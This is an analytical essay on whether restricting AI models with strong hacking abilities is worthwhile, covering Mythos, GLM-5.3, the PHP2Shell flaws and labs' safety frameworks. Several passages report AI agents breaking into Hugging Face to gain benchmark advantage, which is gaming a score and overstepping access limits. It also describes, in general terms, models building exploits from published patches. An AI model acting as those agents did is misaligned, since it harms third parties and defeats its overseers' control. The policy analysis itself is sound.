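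Maintainers were already overloaded. Many had been receiving large numbers of worthless AI-written bug reports. Then the reports became good, which in a way was worse because maintainers couldn't ignore them. By early April, Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer tool curl, was spending hours a day on security reports. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

In May, Anthropic partly blamed the low number of patches on timing, since maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public. That was reasonable then but doesn't explain the November figures. By 20 August, the 90 days had run out for all 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May. Even if every patch Anthropic knew of in November had fixed one of those flaws, maintainers would have fixed only 39%.

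By November, Anthropic had sent 3,225 findings to maintainers without an outside review, often because the maintainers asked for them. This is faster, but maintainers then have to weed out the false alarms themselves, which paid security firms would otherwise do. Reports that wait for review can arrive too late to be useful. Garrity counted 18 flaws that maintainers had already patched by the time Anthropic reported them.

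Companies fixed their own code much faster than open-source maintainers did. Anthropic's business customers patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Security. That tool then ran on Opus 4.7, a weaker model that anyone could buy. Over a longer period, open-source maintainers had fixed 97 of the flaws that Anthropic had reported. The companies had paid staff and didn't need to persuade a stranger to accept a change.

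This suggests that open-source software needed people more than it needed a better model. The $100 million in Glasswing credits could be used to write patches as well as find flaws, but not to pay volunteers. Anthropic's initial donation to open-source security was only $4 million. In June, Anthropic said it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them.

Devices can also remain vulnerable after developers release a patch. One of the worst flaws Mythos Preview found was in wolfSSL, a security library that billions of devices use. It would have let an attacker set up a fake bank website that looked genuine to the visitor's device. The developers fixed the flaw, but each device is protected only once someone updates it, and attackers can study the patch in the meantime.

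### Anthropic's forecast

On 2 June, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, between December 2026 and June 2027, and that those companies could release them without safeguards against misuse.

OpenAI was much faster. By 23 June, its restricted GPT-5.5-Cyber was beating Mythos 5 on some important tests, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol opened to the public on 9 July, but with safeguards, so it wasn't the kind of release that worried Anthropic most.

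GLM-5.3 was that case, and it arrived 12 weeks after the forecast, less than half the minimum time predicted. In one test, it built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, according to a Spanish-language article on the Donweb blog. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic wrote on 29 September that models with similar abilities "have now arrived".

Whether GLM-5.3 counts as Mythos-class depends on which Mythos model it is compared with. It was close to the April model at writing attacks but well behind Mythos 5, which had since come out. Anthropic also forecast that "many" companies would have Mythos-class models. By early December the clear cases were OpenAI and, if the April model is the standard, Z.ai. Moonshot's Kimi K3 fell well short in July, and Moonshot deliberately weakened the hacking ability of its next model. So the first dangerous release came sooner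 than Anthropic forecast, and it is too early to judge the rest of the forecast.

Because of this error, an organisation that aimed to finish patching by 2 December, the early end of the range, would have been 96 days late.

Nathan Lambert, cited in Donweb's article, wrote on 6 October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. This is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but not strong evidence, because victims rarely learn which model an attacker used and a careful attack can take months to come to light.

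### Was Mythos overhyped?

Bruce Schneier, a security expert, called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move". In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he argued that journalists repeated Anthropic's claims uncritically, that Mythos isn't really better than other models at finding flaws, and that Anthropic asked people to trust figures it wouldn't explain. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, dismissed the reaction as "drama" and argued that smaller or cheaper models could get similar results, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment*.

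If they are right, the restriction kept very little from attackers. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and found that Mythos Preview was a much clearer advance in writing attacks than in finding flaws.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking tests, most of which measure how well a model writes attacks, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and even the low end is a real jump. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5).

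Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 looked more alike in April and May than they were, for two reasons. Some testers had used an early snapshot of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5 in capability, while partners got a much stronger version. Many of the older tests were also too easy, so both models scored near the maximum.

AISI, which doesn't sell models, also found a significant improvement on long simulated attacks. But AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the model as a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly, a more modest claim than some press coverage made.

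The sceptics have a better case on finding flaws. Epoch AI found that 21 large organisations recorded 142% more serious flaws in April than the 2025 average, and 262% more in May. But Anthropic had just given the partners up to $100 million in credits to look for flaws, and some of the rise would probably have happened if the partners had spent the same amount on an older model.

The most direct comparison comes from curl, whose code people had already checked with several other AI tools. Mythos Preview reported five problems there. Three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a low-severity security flaw. Stenberg saw no evidence that it found more than the earlier tools had. Curl is only one project, and an unusually well-checked one, so the result doesn't show how much Mythos would find in neglected software.

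AISLE, a security start-up that sells a competing product, says that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic publicised. Recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in millions of lines of code, especially if someone has already picked out the right part. Still, the result fits Epoch AI's conclusion that models were already very good at finding flaws before Mythos. Epoch AI thinks Mythos's advantage here is mostly that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws matter. That could help maintainers a good deal, since people's time was the bottleneck.

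Schneier's complaint about secrecy was fair in May but is somewhat weaker now. Publishing an unpatched flaw would help attackers, so Anthropic had to withhold most of the details at first. It now publishes each finding after the disclosure period ends. For those still secret, it posts a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint that lets outsiders check later that Anthropic hasn't changed the details. Garrity's mismatched totals show that the records still needed work.

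The restriction brought Anthropic publicity, but the danger could still be real. Willison thought that calling a model too dangerous to release was a great way to attract attention, but that Anthropic was probably right. He checked one of its examples, a flaw in the OpenBSD operating system that Anthropic said was 27 years old, and found that the code around the fix was that old.

Anthropic's best reason for keeping Mythos from the public was the model's skill at writing attacks, which older models mostly lacked. Defenders need that skill less often. Much of what they needed was help finding and fixing flaws. Models already on sale in April could do a lot of that work, so many organisations outside Glasswing could have started it without waiting for an invitation.

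## Is restricting access worthwhile if the same capability will soon be free?

Restricting a model that is good at hacking is probably worthwhile even if a free equivalent is only months away, as long as defenders use those months to fix flaws. It can backfire if it also keeps out many of the people who would fix them. In biology, a delay of a few months would help much less, because defences can take years to build.

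The argument against restrictions has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A model with the same ability and no restrictions will soon be available.
2. People who want to misuse that ability will switch to the unrestricted model.
3. Therefore the restriction burdens honest users and stops nobody else.

Restricting access can still be worthwhile even if both premises are true. If a restriction stops an attack in May, a rival's release in September doesn't undo that, especially if the intended victim has fixed the flaw by then. The argument against restriction also requires the delay to be too short to be useful, which depends on how quickly defenders work.

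### Is an unrestricted equivalent really coming?

Restricting access to hacking capabilities is mostly worthwhile, even if they will soon be free. Open-weight models trail the frontier by about four to seven months, and their safeguards are weak. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a test by the non-profit SaferAI in which the downloadable GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it.

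When a free equivalent arrives, it matches an older model. By the time GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at writing attacks, Anthropic had the stronger Mythos 5. Epoch AI's experiment with GLM-5.3 suggests that this difference matters most for well-defended targets. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) report that the model took 12 to 48 hours to break into each Firefox release but failed against Google's Chrome, although they spent around $100,000 on each browser.

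So restricting a stronger model may still protect Chrome's users after GLM-5.3's release. Ament and colleagues caution that better prompts or a newer open-weight model might have succeeded, so this protection could be short-lived.

Stronger models also need less information from the defender. GLM-5.3 relied on Firefox's public source code, but Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* tested Mythos Preview on 21 patches to the core of Windows without the source code, which isn't public. The model built eight complete attacks that gave a user with few privileges full control of the machine. Anthropic's public models, with their safeguards off, could also build attacks from patches, but fewer.

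### Which models attackers have used

DeepSeek's R1 has been free to download since January 2025, so an attacker whose priority was avoiding scrutiny could have used it or a similar model for most of that year. Some attackers did choose open-weight models. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, described malware that used Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder to write commands for the infected computer. CERT-UA linked the malware with moderate confidence to APT28, a Russian state hacking group.

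But two of the most serious cases that year involved a closed model. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. In November it reported that a suspected Chinese state group had used Claude to attack about 30 targets and had got into a few of them.

By 2026, more of the reports concerned DeepSeek. *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* (Poireault, 2026) describes a Chinese-speaking attacker who used DeepSeek's models to attack organisations in Asia. Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reports that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they started using AI for routine tasks and malware development.

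| Reported | Attacker | Model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 2025 | Probably APT28 | Qwen2.5-Coder (open-weight) |
| August 2025 | A criminal extorting at least 17 organisations | Claude (closed) |
| November 2025 | A suspected Chinese state group | Claude (closed) |
| July 2026 | A Chinese-speaking attacker | DeepSeek (open-weight) |
| August 2026 | Chinese state-affiliated groups | DeepSeek (open-weight) |

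Five cases can't establish that attackers are migrating to open-weight models. None of them shows a group abandoning Claude or ChatGPT because of a restriction. Chinese attackers also have other reasons to use DeepSeek, which is cheap and works well in Chinese, while Anthropic and OpenAI don't offer their services in China. Attackers who use an open-weight model may also still rely on a company to host it. The malware that CERT-UA found sent its requests to Qwen through Hugging Face, an American hosting company that could in principle have noticed and blocked them.

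The reports are also a biased sample, because attackers who run downloaded models privately are usually discovered only after they make a mistake. Open-weight models could therefore account for a much larger share of actual misuse than of published cases.

Still, the 2025 cases are good evidence that misusers don't always switch to free models as soon as they can. The state group had free alternatives but chose a closed model whose developer might catch it, presumably because Claude was better at long tasks. When Anthropic caught the group, it banned the accounts as it found them and warned the organisations under attack. It couldn't have done either if the group had run R1 on its own machines.

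This benefit shrinks as free models improve. Lee (2026) argues in *Dark models* that AI is making Chinese cyberattacks harder to detect and punish. Security researcher Joshua Saxe thinks people have been worrying about the wrong model. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, he points out that no single task holds back most of the criminal economy. Criminals have to break in, stay in, spread through a network and get paid, and a private model that is decent at many of these jobs could let one person manage a team of hacking agents.

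If that is right, a gang might gain more from a mediocre model that nobody can switch off than from a few days of access to a brilliant one. Although this is only a prediction about criminals, it is a good reason not to judge a restriction by the best model alone.

### What a few months can buy

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University and former OpenAI board member, calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), Toner argues that trying to permanently stop a capability from spreading would require increasingly intrusive controls as it gets cheaper to reproduce. Toner recommends that governments instead treat its first appearance as a warning and prepare for it to become widely available.

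A simple calculation illustrates how much a delay before free access could help defenders. Suppose a new AI model can exploit many weaknesses, and defenders fix 15% of the remaining ones each month (an invented rate). After *t* months, they have fixed a share of 1 − 0.85^*t*, or about 28% after two months and 56% after five.

Suppose also that attackers do damage in proportion to the weaknesses still open. With no restriction, each month's damage is 85% of the previous month's, so the total is about 6.7 times the first month's damage (1 + 0.85 + 0.85² + …). The first five months account for 56% of it.

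Now add a restriction that stops 60% of misuse until a free equivalent arrives, and none afterwards. If defenders work at the same speed either way, the restriction prevents this share of all the damage:

share of misuse stopped × share of weaknesses fixed in the window

Even if the equivalent arrives on schedule and every misuser switches to it that day, as the critics assume, a two-month window prevents 0.6 × 28%, or about 17%, of the damage. A five-month window prevents about 33%.

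We have to weigh this benefit against the legitimate use that the restriction prevents. If the weaknesses would have caused $1 billion of damage in total, a five-month restriction avoids about $334 million of it, so it is worthwhile if the lost use is worth less than about $67 million a month. Each extra month avoids less damage than the one before, because fewer weaknesses are left to protect, while honest users lose roughly the same amount each month.

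The most doubtful assumption is that defenders work at the same speed. A restriction that shuts out attackers also shuts out some of the people who would have found and fixed flaws. Here is what happens to total damage if repairs are slower during a five-month restriction and return to 15% a month afterwards:

| Weaknesses fixed each month during the restriction | Total damage compared with no restriction |
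| --- | --- |
| 15% | 33% less |
| 10% | 16% less |
| 5% | 5% more |

In the last row, the restriction does harm overall even though it stops most misuse while it lasts. Attackers get the equivalent in month five and find over three-quarters of the weaknesses still open.

Real repair rates vary widely. Mozilla fixed hundreds of flaws in a single Firefox release, while volunteers maintaining open-source projects were fixing only about 2% a month of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them, as far as Anthropic knew. At 2% a month, developers fix about 10% of the weaknesses in a five-month window, and the restriction prevents only about 6% of the damage. But those volunteers lacked time rather than AI, so opening the model to everyone probably wouldn't have sped them up much.

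### How many defenders to let in

Admitting more organisations should speed up repairs, but each one could also leak access. Suppose each has an independent 0.1% chance of a leak every month, and that 50 organisations fix 10% of weaknesses a month while 200 fix 15%, the same share that everyone working together would fix. As a worst case, assume that any leak happens on the first day and makes the restriction useless.

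| | 50 organisations | 200 organisations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Damage prevented in five months if nothing leaks | 16% | 33% |
| Chance of at least one leak | 22% | 63% |
| Expected damage prevented | 13% | 12% |

With these invented numbers, the two effects almost exactly cancel out. Real leaks are usually less damaging than this, which favours the larger group. A stolen login gives a few people temporary access that the developer can cancel, and Anthropic's restriction on Mythos Preview didn't collapse when outsiders got in during the spring. A theft of the weights would be much closer to the worst case, but users of a hosted model never receive the weights, so admitting more of them adds less to that risk.

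Organisations beyond the first 200 may also add little. It makes sense to start with those whose software protects the most people, then add others as long as each one fixes enough to justify the extra exposure.

### What counts as added risk

Restricting access to a model can only prevent the harm it adds beyond what people could already do without it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) calls this marginal risk and sets out six steps for assessing it. The paper applies these steps to earlier studies of misuse and finds that most hadn't shown how much risk open models add beyond that of existing technology such as search engines.

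The steps work for GLM-5.3 too, if we take Epoch AI's Firefox experiment as the example:

| Step | Applied to GLM-5.3 |
| --- | --- |
| Identify the threat | An attacker reads a published fix and attacks users before the update reaches them |
| Assess the risk without open models | Experts could already do this, given enough time |
| Assess existing defences | Firefox updates weekly, and its built-in protections stop many simple attacks |
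| Look for evidence of added risk | GLM-5.3 attacked six releases for about $1,000 each |
| Ask how easily people can defend against it | Mozilla can hold back fixes until they are ready to ship |
| State what is uncertain | Whether criminals can do the same without Epoch AI's preparation |

The answer depends a lot on who the attacker is. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) says developers often leave this vague, and proposes describing an imagined attacker by technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. An intelligence agency with its own experts gains little from GLM-5.3, but someone with $1,000 and no training could gain a great deal.

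Epoch AI designed its test to imitate an unsophisticated hacker, but the test doesn't quite show what such a person could do. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, partly to build a realistic test environment. A hacker without skilled colleagues might get stuck long before the $1,000 stage, at least until somebody shares a ready-made set-up. However, neither Z.ai nor any other company hosting the model interrupted the work, which the team had described only as a security exercise.

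Estimates of added risk also depend on the baseline, and Zhang notes that analysts often struggle to agree on one. GLM-5.3 adds a lot of risk compared with no AI at all, but less compared with the previous open-weight model. Measuring only against the last release has the same weakness as Anthropic's jailbreak scale, because many small increases can add up.

Preparation includes more than fixing flaws. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides it into avoiding harmful uses, defending against them and remedying the damage. A hospital that can't replace an old scanner can still disconnect it from the internet and keep backups that ransomware can't reach. These steps take weeks rather than years, so even organisations that patch slowly can benefit from a short delay.

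### The vulnerabilities of October 2026

In October 2026, a run of very serious software flaws became public within a few weeks, and people started calling the month "Black October". The best-documented case suggests a more complicated explanation than hacking skill having spread too far, which is how some observers saw it.

That case is PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP, the programming language behind more than 70% of websites. If a request made PHP run out of memory at a particular moment, PHP could leave half-finished data behind and later treat it as valid. On some common set-ups, an attacker could use this to run code on the server without logging in.

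The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) traces the problem to 2024, when a developer noticed the first signs while fixing something else. Nobody knew how to exploit it. Every proposed fix had a serious drawback, such as breaking existing websites, and the security team, which worked by consensus, couldn't agree on one. The Foundation calls the delay "a structural failure".

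On 11 August 2026, the security firm Calif and OpenAI separately reported that the problem was exploitable. The Foundation made it the top priority and put several people on it full time. The fix still took 71 days, until 21 October. GLM-5.3's weights were public for the last 54 of those days.

There seems to be no evidence that an attacker found these flaws with GLM-5.3 or any other open-weight model. The people known to have found them were defenders using closed models. Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell* that Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol, and that Google's security company Wiz later found the flaws with Sol and Gemini 4 Argon. OpenAI presented this as proof of a "Defender's Window" in which AI finds flaws before criminals do.

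Calif said that it had used only generally available models and that knowing PHP's history had mattered more than the choice of model. The defenders got ahead of attackers without needing a restricted model, so the restriction on Mythos doesn't explain their success. But a patient attacker with an ordinary account might have found the same flaws if the safeguards had let the work through. PHP had been scanned with Claude Mythos earlier in the year, but the Foundation credits the later reports with making the danger clear.

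The restricted tools were of some use. The Foundation checked reports and attacks with OpenAI's Daybreak Red, and it needed the help because AI had also increased the number of bad reports. Between July and late October, the team published 15 flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that were wrong, duplicated or impossible to reproduce.

PHP planned to publish the fix on 22 October, but news of the flaws leaked on the 20th. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell* (2026) reports that the leak gave the flaws' identifiers and a severity score but didn't explain how they worked. Greig's *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (2026) reports that PHP brought the release forward by a day, and that governments and companies took hundreds of websites offline while they waited.

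The PHP Foundation blamed two of the companies that knew about the flaw before it was made public. It said that Calif had let out a video of the attack and that Chainguard, which sells secured software, had published fixes about six hours early (Gooding, 2026, *PHP Foundation Says Chainguard Broke Security Embargo Ahead of Emergency Patches*). This was a leak of information about a flaw rather than of access to a model, but the trade-off is the same. PHP needed outside help to prepare the fix, and each helper made the flaw harder to keep secret.

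It isn't clear whether attacks began before the fix came out. The Hacker News said on the day of the release that nobody had reported any attacks. Two days later, *Is this the new cyber normal?* (Silcock, 2026) linked to a security company's report that attacks had begun by the time the fix came out.

Many servers may never get the fix. Of roughly 1.5 million internet-facing hosts whose PHP version was visible, 59% ran a version too old to get fixes from the PHP project. The project hadn't yet confirmed that the old versions had the flaws, and some Linux distributors supply their own fixes. But restricting AI models for longer wouldn't have gotten a server fixed if its owner never updates it.

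In September, attackers also began exploiting a critical flaw in GitLab, a service that programmers use to store and manage code, one day after the flaw became public (Arghire, *GitLab Vulnerability Exploited One Day After Disclosure*, 2026). In October, the company had to patch two flaws with the maximum severity score of 10 (eSecurity Planet, *GitLab Patches Second 10.0 RCE Flaw in October, Forcing Another Security Update*, 2026).

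Even a careful user could get the repair wrong. The Hacker News' *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux’s GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw* (2026) describes how the volunteers behind Alpine Linux upgraded GitLab, then discovered that they were still vulnerable because their copy of Ruby, the programming language GitLab runs on, had the same flaw. They rebuilt the server after someone tried to attack it.

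The spread of AI may well have shortened the time between a fix and an attack. Silcock writes that people now point language models at a project as soon as it announces a security patch, and Epoch AI's Firefox results show that an open-weight model can do this work. But closed models can do it too, and attackers exploited some flaws within a day long before these models existed. So although October is good evidence that AI has sped up the discovery of flaws, it is weak evidence that open-weight models caused the trouble.

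### Lambert's second thoughts

In his early October post, Nathan Lambert found no serious attacks publicly attributed to GLM-5.3. He also wrote that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had leaked as a download in April. Lambert expected that such a leak would have led to more attacks, but thought it would have sped up an existing trend rather than created a new kind of danger.

In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), written after PHP2Shell, Lambert largely stands by the claim but admits to being nervous about it. Lambert concedes that "fine" may be the wrong word for a long and expensive change in how everyone maintains software, and gives more credit to the safety researchers who had predicted a period of instability rather than a catastrophe.

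This seems about right, though it settles less than it appears to. A leak in April would have given Glasswing's partners no head start, but they had been working for almost five months when GLM-5.3 arrived. If its release was uneventful, the danger may always have been exaggerated, or the head start may have worked. We can't tell which from the public evidence.

Lambert also mentions the theft of billions of dollars from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance that month, but warns that the industry has always had large thefts. The case is a poor example of open models causing harm. The security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post in November that the only new step was hijacking an AI tool belonging to Binance, and that the other steps needed no AI.

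### How open models help defenders

Lambert thinks open models help keep attackers and defenders in balance, and their practical advantages support that view. AISI notes that organisations can run an open-weight model privately, adapt it to their own work and rely on it not to change or disappear. That reliability is especially useful in an emergency. Anthropic's partners lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks in June because of a government order, but nobody could have cut off their access to a model on their own servers in that way.

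Privacy matters in security work because a company investigating a break-in may have to give the model passwords, customer records and working attack code. Closed models' safeguards can also get in the way. In July they hindered Hugging Face's response to a break-in, and the company turned to GLM-5.2. Closed models from OpenAI had carried out that break-in, and ChinaTechNews' *Washington Wants To Limit Chinese AI Models* (2026) explains that they were looking for information that would raise their score on a hacking benchmark.

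Open models also reach people whom vetting leaves out. Z.ai argued for GLM-5.3 partly on the grounds that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced tools too, Baptista and Chen report. Epoch AI's experiment shows the benefit. To break into the latest Firefox versions, GLM-5.3 had to use an additional, unpublished flaw. Ament and colleagues reported the flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October.

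Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that a defence that stops one attack can then stop millions. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. Each is right about some targets. Browser makers with paid engineers and weekly updates can probably use a free model to improve their security faster than criminals can use it to attack. A hospital with old equipment and one overworked technician can't improve its security that quickly, even with the same model.

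For this reason, the best time to release an open hacking model is probably after slower defenders have had time to prepare. Z.ai's two-week delay followed this logic but was far too short for most repairs. Epoch AI also recommends reducing the time defenders need, by keeping fixes private until they are ready to install and sending them to users sooner.

### Why biology is different

A browser developer can send a repair for a flaw to hundreds of millions of computers in days, but people can't be protected against a new disease that quickly. The first Covid-19 vaccines were authorised about 11 months after the virus's genome was published, which was exceptionally fast, and most of the world waited much longer for a dose. Better ventilation, stockpiles of protective equipment and early-warning systems take years to put in place.

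In the simple model above, suppose society closes 1% of its remaining biological weaknesses each month, which is also an invented figure. A five-month restriction then gives it time to close about 5% of them. Closing 56%, as the faster defenders did in five months, would take almost seven years.

A short delay therefore allows little time for repair. It could still be worthwhile, because an engineered pandemic could kill millions, and preventing even a small share of that expected harm may justify a lot of inconvenience to biologists. Some useful measures also take less time than vaccines. Companies that make DNA to order can check each customer and compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences, and governments could require this within months.

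In biology, the main aim has to be preventing access rather than delaying it, and a single capable open-weight release anywhere would defeat that aim. The substitution argument is therefore in one way stronger for biology than for hacking. If an unrestricted equivalent is coming within months, one company's restriction can't delay access long enough for society to prepare.

Evaluators haven't measured the lag in biology as they have in hacking, so it is much less certain that a free equivalent is coming. The existing evidence isn't comforting. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tested the larger one on practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. Zhang reports that the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and that the best models were within five points of the estimated score of human experts. DeepSeek and Moonshot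 already had downloadable models that did about as well.

These results show that the risk a model adds depends heavily on the baseline. Gpt-oss added little risk compared with the other models that were free to download, but the whole group may have added a good deal compared with a world in which no such model was free.

High scores on questions about laboratory work don't show that a novice could make a weapon. Doing the work is harder than answering questions about it, and an attacker would still need equipment, materials and practical skill. If those are the main obstacles, a free model that answers questions well adds less danger than its scores suggest. If the main obstacle is missing knowledge, free models already create some of the danger that restrictions are meant to prevent. Finding out which is true would be a better use of the next few months than arguing about whether restrictions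 work in general.

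## Can companies and governments keep restrictions in place when rivals do not?

A company can keep its own safeguards whatever its rivals do, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all written rules that let them take a rival's weaker safeguards into account. Governments have done little to constrain those rivals. The US government's pre-release review is voluntary and leaves out open-weight models. The European Union's rules cover the largest open-weight models, but regulators cannot recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it.

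### What the companies' own rules allow

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta each publish a safety framework that sets out which abilities the company considers dangerous and what it will do before releasing a model that has them.

OpenAI deals with careless rivals most directly. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements", the company wrote in OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The full clause, in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, requires OpenAI to confirm rigorously that this has happened. It may then lower its safeguards in that area only if it:

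- judges that doing so won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- says publicly that it is making the change
- stays more protective than the other developer and shares information to support that claim

The last condition is meant to avoid a race to the bottom, and it does constrain OpenAI when the rival hosts its model. It hardly matters when the rival publishes weights, because users can remove a downloaded model's safeguards, so almost any safeguard OpenAI keeps would be more protective. How far OpenAI can loosen its safeguards then depends almost entirely on its own judgement about overall risk.

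OpenAI also considers rivals in its ordinary release decisions. When its internal safety group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, one factor is the "baseline risk from other deployments". OpenAI doesn't apply the three conditions to this step, so a rival's release could affect a decision without OpenAI announcing it.

Anthropic changed its position in February 2026. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company had previously promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of risk. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that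 if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace, but acknowledges that this situation hasn't arisen yet.

Anthropic says that, whatever its rivals do, it will maintain or improve its current protections for models that could help someone with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. If it goes ahead with a risky model partly because rivals already pose the same risk, it has to explain the comparison in a risk report and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. When the comparison is a major reason for the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

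Anthropic's policy sets thresholds in four areas, and hacking isn't one of them. The policy therefore puts few limits on how the company loosens Fable's cyber safeguards. Anthropic loosened them in September, weeks after GLM-5.3 had matched Fable at finding flaws.

Google DeepMind treats rivals as one factor among several. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) says that if similar public models have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". The passage doesn't require Google to announce a decision made on this basis or to stay safer than the rival. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the document, criticises it for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

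Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* uses a different baseline. It counts an outcome as a new risk if people couldn't achieve it with existing tools and no general-purpose AI, so a rival's release doesn't make Meta's model look safer. The previous version set its thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" an attack, which is hard to say of any model once a rival has a similar one. The new version also counts models that "substantially contribute" to an attack. But Meta had promised to stop development if it couldn't mitigate a critical risk, and now it may continue if it judges the catastrophic risks acceptable.

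| Developer | Can a rival's weaker safeguards count? | Main condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Yes, explicitly | Announce the change and stay more protective than the rival |
| Anthropic | Yes, in deciding whether to go ahead | Explain the reasoning, with board and trust approval if it is a major factor |
| Google DeepMind | Yes, for misuse | Google judges the remaining risk acceptable |
| Meta | Not in its definition of a new risk | The baseline is a world without general-purpose AI |

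### Realism or a race to the bottom?

The best argument for these clauses is that a safeguard can stop being useful once people can get the same help from a model they download for free. A company that promised never to adjust its safeguards might also break that promise the first time keeping it became expensive, and a public procedure for making changes would be better than a quiet exception.

Holden Karnofsky, who advocated Anthropic's change, thinks the earlier strategy of specific commitments was a mistake and prefers ambitious public goals. Critics see a trust problem. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi objects that Anthropic abandoned a commitment not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. OpenAI's clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reports that Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned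 with extreme risks from AI, was among those who commented on it.

Small increases in risk can also add up. Suppose a careless release raises expected harm from 100 to 150 units, and five careful developers would each add 5 more by relaxing their safeguards. Each can fairly say that its own 3% increase is small, but together they would add 25 units, or about 17%.

Under Google's wording, two companies could in principle take turns weakening their safeguards, each citing the other's changes as justification. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rivals prevents this, but the least careful developer's safeguards would still determine how far OpenAI could lower its own. I think OpenAI's clause is clearly better than Google's, mainly because outsiders would know when OpenAI had used it. It would be better still if someone other than OpenAI had to confirm that the overall risk wouldn't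 rise.

There doesn't seem to be a public case of OpenAI using the clause. In August 2026, the month Z.ai released GLM-5.3, OpenAI was tightening its rules. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had paused two weeks of training and was keeping its largest planned training run of that kind on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons: OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and early evidence suggested that its Astra model might reach "Critical", the framework's top level of hacking risk.

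A rival's release doesn't automatically lead to weaker safeguards, at least when a company has just had a serious incident of its own. OpenAI said it was rewriting the whole framework, most of which dates from 2023, so it may drop the clause. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company was still using the existing framework on 1 September, when it rated Astra Critical, its first model to get that rating.

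### The US review of closed models

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that gave officials 60 days to create a system for reviewing frontier models before release. The White House said in early August that it had met the deadline but didn't publish the result.

Under the framework, a developer can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. Selected "trusted partners" also get early access. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reports that the tests of hacking ability are classified, as is the threshold for including a model in the framework. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are included, according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*.

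Most other details come from people who attended or heard about a White House meeting with companies on 4 August. Axios' *Scoop* reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. During the review, the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, log who uses it and limit its own employees' access. Limiting employees' access could hinder a company that uses its unreleased models for research. But it also addresses the risk of harm from models before release, which most release rules miss. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, were running an unreleased model.

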